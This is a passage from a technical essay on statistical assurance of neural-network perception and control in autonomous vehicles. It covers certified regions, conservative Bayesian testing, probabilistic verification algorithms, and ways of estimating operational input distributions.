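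A second verifier can reduce q, but only if its faults are separate from the first verifier's. If each verifier has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound and the faults are independent, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. If shared code accounts for a tenth of each verifier's chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound rises to about one in 10,000.

### Auditing inputs from certified regions

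Testing can put an upper limit on the error rate inside certified regions, whatever causes the errors. Assessors draw *n* inputs at random from C, in proportion to how often they occur in operation, run them through the deployed system and check the outputs against independently established labels. If the true error rate, P(F|C), is x, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent samples is (1 − x)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when x is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. If the test finds no errors, the upper limit on P(F|C) is therefore about 3/n at 95% confidence. If it finds one, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

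An audit that finds no errors in 3,000 inputs gives a limit of 0.001, which would be low enough for the share s above. Lowering the limit to 0.0001, the inside error in the pedestrian example, would take about 30,000 inputs. A limit of one in a million would take about 3 million, the same as without certificates. The audit also has to use the car's own hardware and preprocessing, or it will miss errors that arise there.

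### Conservative Bayesian inference

The 3/n rule uses only the test results. Bayesian inference lets an assessor also use earlier evidence, such as how carefully the engineers developed the software. The assessor expresses this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown failure probability. But assessors can rarely justify a whole distribution, and a prior chosen for convenience may make the claim look better supported than it is. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs, considers every prior consistent with them, and takes the lowest confidence in the claim that any of these priors gives. The prior that gives this lowest confidence is called the least favourable prior.

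Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give an example in which an assessor is 75% confident that a system's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is at most 10⁻⁴. If the tests are independent and none fails, the least favourable prior puts 75% of the probability at exactly 10⁻⁵, where a system that meets the goal is least likely to pass every test. It puts the other 25% just above 10⁻⁴, where an inadequate system is most likely to pass. After *n* tests without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

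0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ / [0.75(1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.25(1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests, compared with about 30,000 under the 3/n rule. The initial belief reduces the number of tests by about a third, so the result depends on good evidence for that 75%.

#### Correlated tests

Salako and Zhao also allow the assessor to doubt that the tests are independent. Their model includes a parameter for the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. If this is higher than the overall failure probability, failures tend to cluster, which makes long runs of successes more likely.

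If test results may be correlated, more successful tests eventually reduce confidence in the system. A system with independent results and a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests and almost no chance of passing several million. A system with perfectly correlated results and a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ either passes every test or fails every test, so it has a 0.9999 probability of passing any number of them. A very long run of successes is therefore evidence for the worse system. In practice, such a run may mean that the tests are too easy or that the procedure for judging outputs misses failures. An audit of certified regions would miss failures if its labels contained the same mistakes as the network's outputs.

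Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the bound. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support a bound of 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ at 99% confidence if the assessor is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor gives a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the bound rises to 0.1, about two thousand times higher. A few failures during testing can help, because a system with perfectly correlated results would not produce a mixture of successes and failures. Confidence also stops falling if the assessor has good reason to believe the system may have no faults, but Salako and Zhao do not expect this of the software in autonomous vehicles.

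#### Incomplete failure records

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study the case where records show that a failure occurred but not what kind. Their example is a monitor that can overrule a vehicle's planned manoeuvre. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by not intervening when it should. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the total failure probability is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision, and needs 95% confidence in a given upper bound.

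Recording the type of failure makes no difference unless a failure occurs. If the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough to reach 95% confidence, and then fails once, regaining that confidence takes about 10¹⁰ more correct decisions if the assessor doesn't know the type of failure and about 10¹³ if the assessor does. At 30 decisions a second, one car would have to drive non-stop for about ten years in the first case and more than ten thousand in the second.

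Knowing the type of failure lowers confidence because a reliable monitor might almost never fail in that way. A monitor that only just meets the goal fails on any given decision with probability 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is the relevant figure when the type is unknown. Once the type is known, the assessor has to consider a monitor that meets the goal but makes that kind of mistake with a probability of only 10⁻¹⁵, the lowest value that the stated beliefs allow, so the failure is much stronger evidence that the monitor is unreliable. If the beliefs include no minimum for each type, a reliable monitor might never make that mistake, so confidence drops to zero and no amount of further success restores it.

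Leaving out the type of failure can therefore produce too much confidence, even in a method designed to be conservative. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures into types and using the lowest result. They do not model mistakes in the records. Such mistakes are hard to avoid here because analysts have to use simulation to reconstruct what would have happened if the monitor had not intervened.

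An audit of certified regions should record the cause of each error. A mislabelled centre image affects one ball, but an error in the verifier casts doubt on every certificate it has produced for that network.

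## Measuring the probability mass of certified regions

The certified shares in the pedestrian example were made up. For a real network, engineers have to find P(C), the probability that an operational input falls in the certified set, because the uncovered mass is one minus P(C). They can integrate the input density over the certified regions if it has a formula. If they have only a sample of operational inputs, they can estimate P(C) as the fraction that falls in those regions. Both methods take the input distribution as given, and obtaining a density is a separate problem.

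### Integrating a density over boxes

Integration is easiest when the certified regions are boxes and the inputs are independent, since a box's probability is then the product of the probabilities of its sides. For a normally distributed input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a value between l and u is

½ [erf((u − μ)/(σ√2)) − erf((l − μ)/(σ√2))],

where erf is the error function, a standard function in numerical software.

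Suppose that *a* and *b* in the toy steering network are independent and normally distributed. The brightness *a* has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and *b* has mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.05. The certified box runs from 0.5 to 0.6 in *a*, from the mean to one standard deviation above it, which has probability 0.341. It runs from 0.2 to 0.3 in *b*, within one standard deviation of the mean, which has probability 0.683. The box therefore has probability 0.341 × 0.683 = 0.233.

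To certify more, one can cut the whole square of possible inputs into equal cells and apply the same interval method to each.

| Cells | Side of each cell | Certified share of the area | Certified probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1/4 | 18.75% | 0.253 |
| 64 | 1/8 | 37.5% | 0.798 |
| 256 | 1/16 | 43.75% | 0.979 |

Going from 64 to 256 cells adds only about 6% of the area but 18% of the probability, because some of the newly certified cells are in places where inputs are common.

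### Branch and bound

A uniform grid wastes effort on cells that hold little undecided probability. On the 64-cell grid, one cell, with *a* from 0.375 to 0.5 and *b* from 0.25 to 0.375, holds 97% of the undecided probability. Halving that cell along *b* certifies another 0.156 of probability and brings the certified total to 0.954 with only 65 cells. Halving it along *a* instead would certify only 0.116.

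Searches that make these choices automatically, such as the program by Li and colleagues, are called branch and bound. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) describes a version that starts with limits of 0 and 1 on the probability that the network is safe. The program takes the most probable undecided regions in batches and bounds the network's outputs on each. If the bounds show that every output for a region is safe, it adds the region's probability to the lower limit, and if they show that every output is unsafe, it subtracts that probability from the upper limit. It then splits each remaining region in two along one input and repeats.

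The lower limit is P(C), and the gap between the limits is the undecided probability. Both limits are valid whenever the program stops, so engineers can end the search as soon as the result is good enough. To choose where to cut, the program tries a cut along each input, evaluates it with quick interval arithmetic, and keeps the most promising one. This rule is the fastest in practice, but the proof that the limits eventually meet doesn't cover it. Cutting the longest side every few steps restores that guarantee and slows the search only slightly.

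The method needs a formula for the probability of a box. Many distributions have one, including mixtures and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution from simpler conditional ones. Correlated normal inputs have no such formula, but they are a linear transformation of independent normal inputs, so Boetius and colleagues add that transformation to the neural network as an extra first layer. They do not account for rounding errors when summing probabilities, which could matter if the target probability is very small.

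Their program took 21 seconds on average for a robustness problem on ACAS Xu, a set of five-input collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. An earlier program took 33 minutes on faster hardware. Their program also solved seven of eight problems within an hour on a harder income-prediction set with one to eight inputs.

We can learn little from these times about how small P(U) can get. Li and colleagues, who cut regions along an estimated safety boundary, also report the undecided probability. On nine ACAS Xu networks, their method left between 0.015 and 0.076 undecided after 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, a competing program, left 0.046 to 0.120 undecided and took longer on every network, while a basic branch and bound did not finish in two hours. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs, Li and colleagues' method left between 0.08 and 0.65 undecided after 13 to 34 seconds.

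The rocket runs were short, but they used a looser stopping rule. The program stopped when every undecided region had a probability at or below a threshold, which was 10⁻⁵ for the aircraft and 10⁻³ for the rocket. Many small regions can still add up, and the rocket's total of 0.65 means that at least 650 remained. Even the best ACAS Xu result leaves an uncovered mass of 0.0153, about 150 times the threshold of 10⁻⁴ that He and colleagues cite for robots handling objects. A longer search would reduce this mass, but each additional input variable makes that harder.

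### Splitting on hidden units

Dividing up the input space is infeasible for images, but the problem can also be divided by the sign of each hidden unit's input. The verifier has to approximate a hidden unit only because its response has a kink where its input changes sign. Once that sign is fixed, the unit is exactly linear. In the toy network, *a* + *b* is never negative, so only the sign of *a* − *b* is in doubt. If *a* is at least *b*, the steering command is −0.1*a* + 0.3*b*, and otherwise it is 0.1(*a* + *b*). Straight lines therefore bound the failing inputs in each case. Integrating the input density over these regions gives a failure probability of about 0.001 after a single split, whereas dividing the input space into 256 cells left a probability of 0.021 undecided.

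*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies this idea to larger networks. It repeatedly takes the case with the widest gap between its lower and upper probability bounds, picks a hidden unit whose sign is not yet fixed, and splits the case in two by that sign. For each new case, it computes linear bounds on the network's output and hidden units, then finds the probability mass of the inputs that satisfy them. One version splits units in the earliest layers first, which works best on fully connected networks. Another also estimates how much each split would tighten the output bound, which works best on convolutional networks.

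The test problems had between 2 and 3,072 inputs, and each program had 120 seconds to decide whether the probability of a correct output was at least 0.95. On handwritten digits (784 inputs), BaB-prob solved every problem for a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, taking a quarter of a second on average. The older program, by Boetius and colleagues, solved a third of them. For the largest convolutional network on small colour photographs (3,072 inputs), the better version of BaB-prob solved a third of the problems and the older program solved none. The older program did better on problems with few inputs, solving 92% of the ACAS Xu problems compared with 48% for BaB-prob.

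Each high-dimensional result gives a probability under slight random noise around one input, so it does not give P(C) for a driving domain. On the image sets, the program also checks the correct label against only one wrong label, chosen at random. To get P(C) for the whole domain, engineers would have to repeat the calculation over regions that together contain most operational images, and know each region's probability.

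The program also estimates its probabilities from 100,000 random samples, so its answers hold with high confidence rather than certainty. If sampling is acceptable, one could just run the noisy images through the network and count the failures. Wang and Tsiotras do this to get reference answers for their smallest networks.

One way to avoid sampling is to integrate the input density over every piece of the input space on which the network is linear. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) encloses the density between two piecewise polynomials and integrates these exactly, which gives guaranteed bounds for any continuous density on a bounded box. But the possible number of pieces grows roughly as the layer width raised to the number of inputs times the number of layers. One of the paper's worked examples, which classifies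 irises, has only two inputs. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 units, so its possible number of pieces is on the order of 10⁵¹.

### Why exact counting is hard

Better programming is unlikely to remove this growth entirely. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove that counting the inputs on which a network violates a property is #P-complete. The class #P consists of problems of counting solutions when each one is quick to check, and a #P-complete problem is as hard as any of them. They translate a logical formula into a network so that each way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one violating input. A fast method for counting violations would therefore also count the solutions of any such formula, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

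If all inputs are equally likely, the failure probability is the number of violations divided by the number of inputs. Exact probabilistic verification includes this case, so it is at least as hard as counting violations. This hardness result concerns the worst case and, as Boetius and colleagues note, doesn't determine which problems are solvable in practice. It also concerns finding all the safe inputs, whereas adding up the probabilities of boxes that a verifier has already certified is easy.

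Exact counting can be slow even for small networks. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, it took 196 and 234 minutes for two networks, each with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. The paper's sampling method, ε-ProVe, took less than half a second and found a safe share within 2% of the exact one.

### Volume is not probability

ε-ProVe reports the safe share of an input range by volume. For one ACAS Xu network, it found 2,462 safe regions in 27 seconds, which together filled 97.47% of the range under study. This percentage would equal the probability of a safe input only if aircraft encountered every combination of distance, angle and speed equally often.

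A certified set's share of the area can differ greatly from its probability. With 64 cells, the toy network's certified set fills 37.5% of the area and has a probability of 0.798. If the second patch of road had a mean brightness of 0.6 instead of 0.25, the set would fill the same area, but its probability would be about 0.0002.

Volume can also mislead within a single region. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, use decision trees to propose boxes that look safe, then test each box on fresh inputs drawn uniformly from it. If the network passes all *n* tests, where

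n ≥ ln δ / ln R,

then at least a share R of the box's volume is safe, except with probability δ. For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this takes 1,379 tests. The remaining 0.5% of the volume may be unsafe, and if operational inputs are a hundred times as dense there as in the box on average, it holds half the box's probability.

The remedy is to draw the test inputs from the operational distribution, restricted to the box. The same formula applies, with R as a share of probability. Any remaining failures count toward the inside error, because a region that has only passed tests is not strictly certified.

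### Counting operational inputs

The 3/n rule for audits also works for P(U), the probability that an input falls outside the certified set. If engineers draw *n* inputs from operation and all of them fall inside the set, P(U) is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. If some fall outside, a binomial calculation gives the limit. With 103 out of 10,000 outside, which matches the pedestrian example, the estimate of P(U) is 0.0103 and the 95% upper limit is about 0.0121.

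Counting the inputs that lie in C doesn't require a formula for the density, and the number of inputs needed doesn't depend on their dimension. Counting also works when regions overlap, which makes integration awkward, because each input is counted once however many regions contain it. The inputs don't need labels, because we only check whether each one lies in C.

The draws have to be independent, so consecutive video frames do not qualify. They also have to represent the whole ODD, so a summer trial is not enough if the ODD includes snow. Engineers cannot reuse the inputs around which they built the certified regions, because each of those inputs lies in its own region and the count would give P(C) = 1 for any network. They have to fix C first and then draw new inputs.

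### Stored images and new images

This last condition is very hard to meet for images. Suppose engineers certify a ball around each image in a large collection and then measure how often a new camera image falls inside one of the balls. With the usual radius of 8 grey levels, a new image is outside a ball if even one of its pixel values differs from the centre image's by more than 8.

A second photograph of the same scene may fall outside the ball around the first. Suppose the first image has 7,056 values, the smaller size in the steering study by Ghalan and colleagues, and the second differs only by independent random noise in each value. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, the second photograph falls in the ball 64% of the time. If it is 3 grey levels, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. Scenes also change as the car moves, so the union of balls around stored images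 will usually have a probability close to zero.

Robustness studies usually report the share of new test images for which the verifier can certify a ball centred on the image. This share can be high because each image is at the centre of its ball. But computing it requires running the verifier on every image after it arrives, so it does not measure the probability mass of the regions that engineers certified beforehand. Without labels, the share also includes balls throughout which the network gives the same wrong answer.

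### The comparison with plain testing

If the certified label must also be correct, the share of certified images can never exceed ordinary accuracy. A ball of radius r around an input X contains X itself, so a proof that the network gives the correct label throughout the ball implies that it gives the correct label at X. Hence

P(ball around X certified with the correct label) ≤ P(network correct at X) = 1 − P(F).

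The same holds for each image in any labelled sample. If a network classifies 9,900 of 10,000 operational images correctly and the verifier certifies 9,000 of them, testing alone bounds the failure probability at about 0.012 with 95% confidence. Counting every uncertified image as a failure gives a bound of about 0.105, which is almost nine times larger and takes far more computing time to obtain.

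Certifying regions in advance gives no tighter bound than plain testing on a labelled sample. The certified bound counts the failures inside C and every input outside it, while plain testing counts only the inputs that actually fail. Suppose that 103 of 10,000 labelled inputs for the pedestrian detector lie outside C, and that the network fails on two of those and on one input inside C. Plain testing counts three failures and gives an upper limit of about 0.0008 on the failure probability. The certified bound counts 104 possible failures and gives a limit of about 0.012.

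This is a serious objection to using certificates merely to bound average error when a labelled operational sample is available. They can still help in a few situations:

- **Labels are scarce.** If engineers establish the correct output once for each region, they can measure P(U) with unlabelled recordings, which a fleet of cars can collect by the million. They still have to bound the inside error separately.
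- **The density has a formula.** Integration can then show that P(U) is below one in a million without 3 million draws, provided that the verifier can certify enough of the domain. This suits controllers with a handful of inputs.
- **The location of failures matters.** Fixed regions show which inputs lack a proof, so a monitor can flag them, whereas a measured error rate is only an average.

A certificate also covers inputs near the tested one that the sample happened to miss, which gives some protection if the distribution shifts slightly.

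### Certificates along lines of images

In the steering study, each certified set is a line of images between a clear view and a degraded one. On the arterial road, Ghalan and colleagues used 133 camera positions and let the strength of the fog, darkness or low sun vary between positions. Testing every combination of ten strengths per position would take 10¹³³ tests, but the proof took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

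A line of images has probability zero under a density over pixel values, and so do 133 lines together, no matter how many combinations such a proof covers. The uncovered mass and the bound on the failure probability are therefore both 1. Counting how many new camera images fall on the lines would give the same answer, since an image would almost never lie exactly on one.

To make a probability claim, engineers would have to describe inputs by pose and strength of degradation instead of by pixels. They would need a distribution over both, including how often each kind of weather or light occurs. For example, if a network were certified only for fog strengths up to 0.8, and the fog was no denser than that in 90% of foggy driving, the certified share for fog would be 0.9. If the proof covers every strength from 0 to 1, the distribution within that range doesn't matter.

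The poses are harder to cover. The study used one pose every eight steering steps, or about every 14 metres at 20 mph, but the car also passes through every position in between. Single poses, like single images, have zero probability under a continuous distribution, so the verifier would have to cover intervals of position along the road, as well as small differences in heading and distance from the lane centre. Blending two neighbouring views would not reliably cover the positions between them, because objects move across the image as the car advances.

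Real fog would also have to resemble the blended images closely enough to affect the network in the same way. Ghalan and colleagues rejected a standard fog formula because the network reacted much more strongly to it than to the simulator's fog, although the images looked similar. They also left out rain, which the simulator draws with random variation that a blend of two images cannot represent.

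The definition of a demand would also need care, because the proof limits the average steering deviation over the lap, not the deviation in each image. On the arterial road, the network trained on all conditions drove safely in fog and at night but received no certificate for either. Its average deviation stayed within the limit at every strength that was held constant over the lap, and exceeded it, by about 20%, only when the strength varied from pose to pose in the worst possible way. If fog always had the same strength along the whole route, those varying combinations would have probability zero, but the bound would still count all foggy driving as uncovered.

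Ghalan and colleagues do not use an input distribution or make any claim about failure probability. They present the proofs as a complement to simulation, and a set with zero probability can still be useful for finding failures between test conditions.

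## Where the input density comes from

Counting recorded inputs estimates P(U) without a density, but it is not enough where recordings are scarce. If none of 10,000 recorded inputs falls in a region, its probability is below about 0.0003 at 95% confidence, and any lower figure requires an assumption about how the distribution continues beyond the data. Counting also gives a misleading estimate if the recordings come from a different distribution than the one in operation, such as tests deliberately run in bad weather.

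*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the sources engineers should use for the distribution of each ODD parameter: real-world data, then data from a representative simulation, then an assumption with a physical rationale, and finally expert knowledge or an existing standard. If engineers have none of these, they mark the parameter as undefined. A driving model will probably mix several sources, because statistics on rain are much easier to find than statistics on pedestrians stepping out from behind vans.

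### Fleet logs

A fleet log is a sample of the inputs that vehicles encountered in operation. Engineers label the recordings by condition and estimate each condition's frequency from its share of the recordings. They also count driving scenarios in the same logs. The main risk is selection bias, because a log covers only the driving that one fleet did.

Waymo has reported 170.7 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, all in four metropolitan areas, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Although this sample is large, more miles in the same four areas would not show how often it snows in a fifth area.

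Smaller datasets can be lopsided in other ways. In *BATON* (2026), a collection of everyday driving with the driver-assistance software openpilot, five of the 150 drivers supplied 31.3% of the hours, while 80 supplied less than half an hour each. Among the 57.9 hours with a known time and place, 58% were at night. Weighting can correct a skew like this if the labels record it. For a service that does 15% of its driving at night, each night hour would count as 0.26 hours and each daytime hour as about 2. But the dataset has no weather labels, so weighting can't correct for weather, and it can't make up for conditions that are absent from the log.

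Training data are often a poor substitute for a log because, as Dong and colleagues note, engineers tend to balance them so that the network performs well on every category, including rare ones. Dong and colleagues suggest assembling a separate operational dataset from the records of similar products, weights chosen by experts, and simulated inputs.

### Kernel density estimation

Kernel density estimation turns a sample into a density by placing a small bump of probability on each recorded input and averaging the bumps. For *n* recorded inputs X₁, …, Xₙ with *d* variables each, the estimate is

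p̂(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σⱼ K((x − Xⱼ) / h).

The kernel K is the shape of the bump, often a normal density, and the bandwidth *h* sets its width. Zhao and colleagues use a kernel density estimate in their cell method and refit it to resampled data to gauge its error.

A small bandwidth leaves almost no probability between the recorded inputs, while a large one smooths away real differences in density. Engineers often choose the bandwidth by cross-validation. They fit the density to part of the data with several bandwidths and keep the one that gives the held-out data the highest density.

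This choice matters most beyond the last recorded value. Suppose the strongest of 1,000 recorded crosswinds is 20 m/s, and the certificates cover winds up to 23 m/s. With a normal kernel, the bump centered on the strongest record adds a probability of about 10⁻¹² above 23 m/s if *h* is 0.5 m/s, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ if it is 1 m/s, and 7 × 10⁻⁵ if it is 2 m/s. No recorded wind is that strong, so the data cannot show which figure is right. Counting alone would give an upper limit of 0.003 on the probability of a wind above 23 m/s.

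Accuracy also falls quickly as the number of variables grows. In many dimensions the recorded inputs lie far apart, so the bumps have to be wide to overlap. For smooth densities and the best choice of *h*, the typical error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+4)), so halving it takes 2^((d+4)/2) times as much data. The factor is about 6 for one variable, 64 for eight and 1,024 for sixteen. For images with 7,056 values, it has more than a thousand digits.

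### Densities in a compressed space

The usual way around this problem is to compress the images first. A variational autoencoder does this with two neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called its latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) fits a kernel density to the codes instead of the pixels, because the training images are too sparse in pixel space. Dong and colleagues do the same with 8 latent variables for handwritten digits and 16 for small colour photographs. For an underwater vehicle's camera, they compress 196,608 pixel values to 8 numbers.

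The density then applies to codes, whereas the certificates apply to images. A decoder produces one image per code, so its images, like the lines of blended images, have probability zero under a density over pixel values. Dong and colleagues therefore decode each code into a "clean" image and put a norm ball around it. The latent density weights each ball relative to the others, but this weight isn't the probability that a camera image falls inside the ball. That probability may be close to zero, as the example of two noisy photographs showed.

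Compression also discards detail. In the underwater study, the decoded images keep the essential features of the objects but blur the background. In a street scene, a distant pedestrian may be part of the background, so two images that require different outputs could have almost the same code.

In *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues avoid returning to pixel densities by treating the generator as the source of inputs. They draw a code from a standard normal distribution and pass it through the generator and then the network under test. The probability of a box of codes is a product of normal probabilities, as it was for the toy steering network. Their program computes a box of images that is certain to contain everything the generator produces from those codes, and bounds the network's behaviour across that whole box of images. If the proof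 succeeds, the probability of the box of codes counts as certified. They prove limits on how sharply the output changes between nearby inputs, but the same steps would work for a limit on the output itself.

This gives a sound bound for the generator's images, which may differ from the camera's. If the generator never produces a fallen cyclist, the calculation assigns fallen cyclists probability zero. The generator may also be unreliable for extreme codes. With eight latent variables, a box that leaves out only one in a million codes must extend about 5.3 standard deviations from the mean in each direction. Training involves hardly any codes that extreme, so the images there may not resemble anything a camera would record.

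Latent densities are more reliable when only a rough ranking matters. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) uses them to discard artificial test images that do not resemble the training data. This requires only a threshold between familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas a bound on failure probability requires the actual probabilities.

### Simulators

In a simulator, engineers choose a distribution for each parameter, such as car speed or fog thickness, then draw values and generate inputs from them. They can produce as many inputs as they like, and they know the density of the parameters exactly because they chose it. Even if the simulated images are perfect, the accuracy of the failure bound depends on how well the chosen distributions match real conditions.

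Stefani and colleagues compared assumed input distributions with 1.97 million rows of data from simulated aircraft encounters. They assumed a uniform distribution for the time to closest approach, because this time falls steadily when two aircraft fly at constant speed, and the simulator records at fixed intervals. They assumed a normal distribution for the aircraft's vertical rate, because they judged that aircraft mostly climb or descend at stable rates and seldom at extreme ones.

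The data matched the uniform distribution closely but not the normal one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. On the scale used, values below 0.05 are excellent and values of 0.5 or more are a failure, and the vertical rate scored 1.55. This mismatch does not show what the true distribution is, because the experiments simulated near-collisions rather than ordinary flights and the normal curve was an assumption.

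The vertical rate also depends on the system under test. About 30 seconds before closest approach, the simulated aircraft starts to follow the system's advice, so its vertical rates then reflect the climbs and descents the system has advised. A different network would give different advice and so receive different inputs. Similarly, in a car, each steering command affects the next camera image. A density estimated with one version of the network may therefore not fit the next version.

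Stefani and colleagues check each parameter separately and do not address the joint density, which is what matters for a certified set that depends on several conditions at once.

### Expert models of the domain

Experts can estimate frequencies that nobody has measured, but multiplying separate frequencies can give a badly wrong estimate of how often related conditions occur together. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented domain in which 40% of driving is urban, 30% is in adverse weather and 44% is at 50 km/h or less. Multiplying these gives 5.3% for slow urban driving in adverse weather, but the correct figure is 9.75% because adverse weather and low speeds are both more common on urban roads in this domain.

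They start from frequencies supplied by experts or published statistics, then update them with observations. If the initial frequency of a condition is *y*, the experts' opinion counts as much as n₀ observations, and the condition appears *k* times in *n* recordings, the new estimate is

(n₀y + k) / (n₀ + n).

They express doubt about the experts by letting n₀ range from 5 to 20 and reporting the resulting interval. This works well for common conditions. But if experts give a condition a probability of 0.1% and it never appears in 1,600 recordings, the interval runs from about 3 to 12 in a million, whereas the count alone supports only an upper limit of about 1,900 in a million. The interval covers doubt about how much weight the experts deserve, and its upper end is still an average estimate, so it should not be used as an upper limit in a bound.

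A Bayesian network can represent such dependencies with a table for each variable, giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables it depends on. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, build such networks for automated valet parking. Experts fill in the first version of most tables, and engineers can refine them later with operational or simulated data. The tables grow quickly as a variable depends on more of the others. The parking ODD has two classes of vehicle lighting, five of ambient light, three of rain, five of fog, three of snow and three of speed, so a variable that depended on all six would need a table with 1,350 rows.

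### Probabilistically extended ontologies

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes a way to build a Bayesian network without filling in these tables by hand. An ontology here is a structured description of the ODD that lists the things that can occur, their attributes and the possible classes of each attribute. A probabilistically extended ontology adds a probability for every combination of classes. The modeller proceeds as follows:

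1. Divide each attribute into classes, such as snow, heavy rain, rain and no rain, so that every situation belongs to exactly one combination.
2. Give each attribute its marginal probabilities, which are its overall frequencies regardless of the other attributes.
3. Describe the dependencies with simple rules or functions, for example that it does not snow in warm weather, or that temperature rises towards midday and then falls.
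4. Let an algorithm find a joint distribution that keeps all the marginal probabilities and follows the stated dependencies as closely as possible.
5. Convert the result into a Bayesian network and draw situations from it.

For temperature T and time of day *t*, with a typical daily curve F(t), the fourth step chooses the joint probabilities p(T, t) that minimise

Σ |T − F(t)| p(T, t)

without changing the overall frequency of any temperature or time. A joint distribution with prescribed marginals is called a coupling, and finding the best one is an optimal transport problem, for which standard software exists. Since real temperatures do not follow the curve exactly, the modeller can add noise, and can set its strength to match a measured correlation.

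For example, if the weather is cold 20% of the time and it snows 5% of the time, treating cold and snow as independent would put four-fifths of the snow in warm weather. The rule about snow couples the two so that all the snow falls in cold weather. The weather is then cold with snow 5% of the time, cold without snow 15% of the time, and warm without snow 80% of the time.

Marginal probabilities don't determine joint probabilities, so the result can depend on the stated dependency between conditions. If 5% of driving is in fog and 20% is at night, fog at night could make up anywhere from 0 to 5% of driving, and would make up 1% if the two were independent. For a detector with certificates for everything except fog at night, this share is the uncovered mass. Without data on how often fog and darkness occur together, only the 5% figure is safe to use in a bound.

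#### The train example

Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic train operation, using a model of weather, track, signals, stations, woods and two roads that cross the line. The model's probabilities have very different kinds of support.

| Quantity | Choice in the model | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and fog | Annual frequencies for Germany | Weather statistics |
| Wind speed | Weibull distribution | Weather statistics |
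| Type of line | For example, urban 0.1 and freight 0.4 | Attributed to railway institutes |
| Length and curvature of track sections | Overall frequencies | Railway statistics, assumed to be available |
| Direction of curves | Left and right equally likely | Symmetry |
| Effect of line type on length and curvature | Faster lines have longer, straighter sections | Judgement |
| Number of track sections | 3 to 7, equally likely | Simplification |
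| Signals | Three of four types, all combinations equally likely | Simplification |
| Movement of train and cars | Uniform distributions, no interaction | Simplification |

The model's treatment of car movement near a crossing has almost no support, although it matters much more for a collision than the weather, which is the best-supported part. For instance, the modelled cars don't slow down as they approach the line. Wiesbrock acknowledges this and presents the example as a demonstration of the modelling method. An earlier project used a rudimentary version to generate test scenes for a railway object detector, but the method has not yet had a detailed trial on a real AI system.

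The classes are also coarse. Wiesbrock suggests dividing them until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each class, but concedes that this can hardly be done systematically. The method draws values uniformly within each class, so if "fast" means 50 to 150 km/h, as in one of Wiesbrock's examples, 140 km/h is as likely as 60 km/h.

A model like this supplies the frequency of each condition for the bound, as in the first column of figures for the pedestrian detector. The certified shares still have to come from images of each condition.

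#### Re-weighting existing tests

The same model can correct tests that engineers have already run. Wiesbrock's example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86% if the numbers are reversed, and 90.7% at the German ratio of about four cats to three dogs. To obtain the last figure from either test, one gives each result the weight

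(share of its class in operation) / (share of its class in the test set).

Developers often oversample difficult conditions, so the correction can be large. Suppose the pedestrian detector undergoes 2,500 tests in each of its four conditions and fails once on clear days, 5 times at night, 25 times in fog and 100 times in low sun. The raw failure rate is 0.0131. Weighting each condition's failure rate by how often that condition occurs in operation lowers the overall rate to about 0.0013.

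The single failure on a clear day has a weight of 3.2 and accounts for a quarter of the new estimate. The 100 failures in low sun, with a weight of 0.02 each, account for less than a sixth. One more clear-day failure would raise the estimate by a quarter, so engineers have to recalculate the confidence limits after re-weighting, as Wiesbrock points out. They also need tests in every class that occurs in operation, and the tests within each class have to resemble the operational inputs. If all the fog tests were in light fog, re-weighting the whole class would not show how the detector performs in dense fog.

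### Why the tails matter so much

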